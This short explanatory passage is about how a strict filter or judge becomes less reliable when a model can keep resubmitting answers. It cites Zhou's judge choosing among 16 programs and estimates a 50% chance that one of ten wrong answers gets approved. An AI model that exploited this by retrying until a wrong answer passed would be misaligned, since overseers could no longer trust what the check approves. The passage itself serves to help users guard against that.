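A strict filter also becomes less reliable if the model can keep trying, just as Zhou's judge became less reliable when it could choose from 16 programs. Even at the strict threshold, there is a 50% chance that at least one of ten independent wrong answers will be approved. The user has to count the rejected attempts or set the threshold higher to allow for them.
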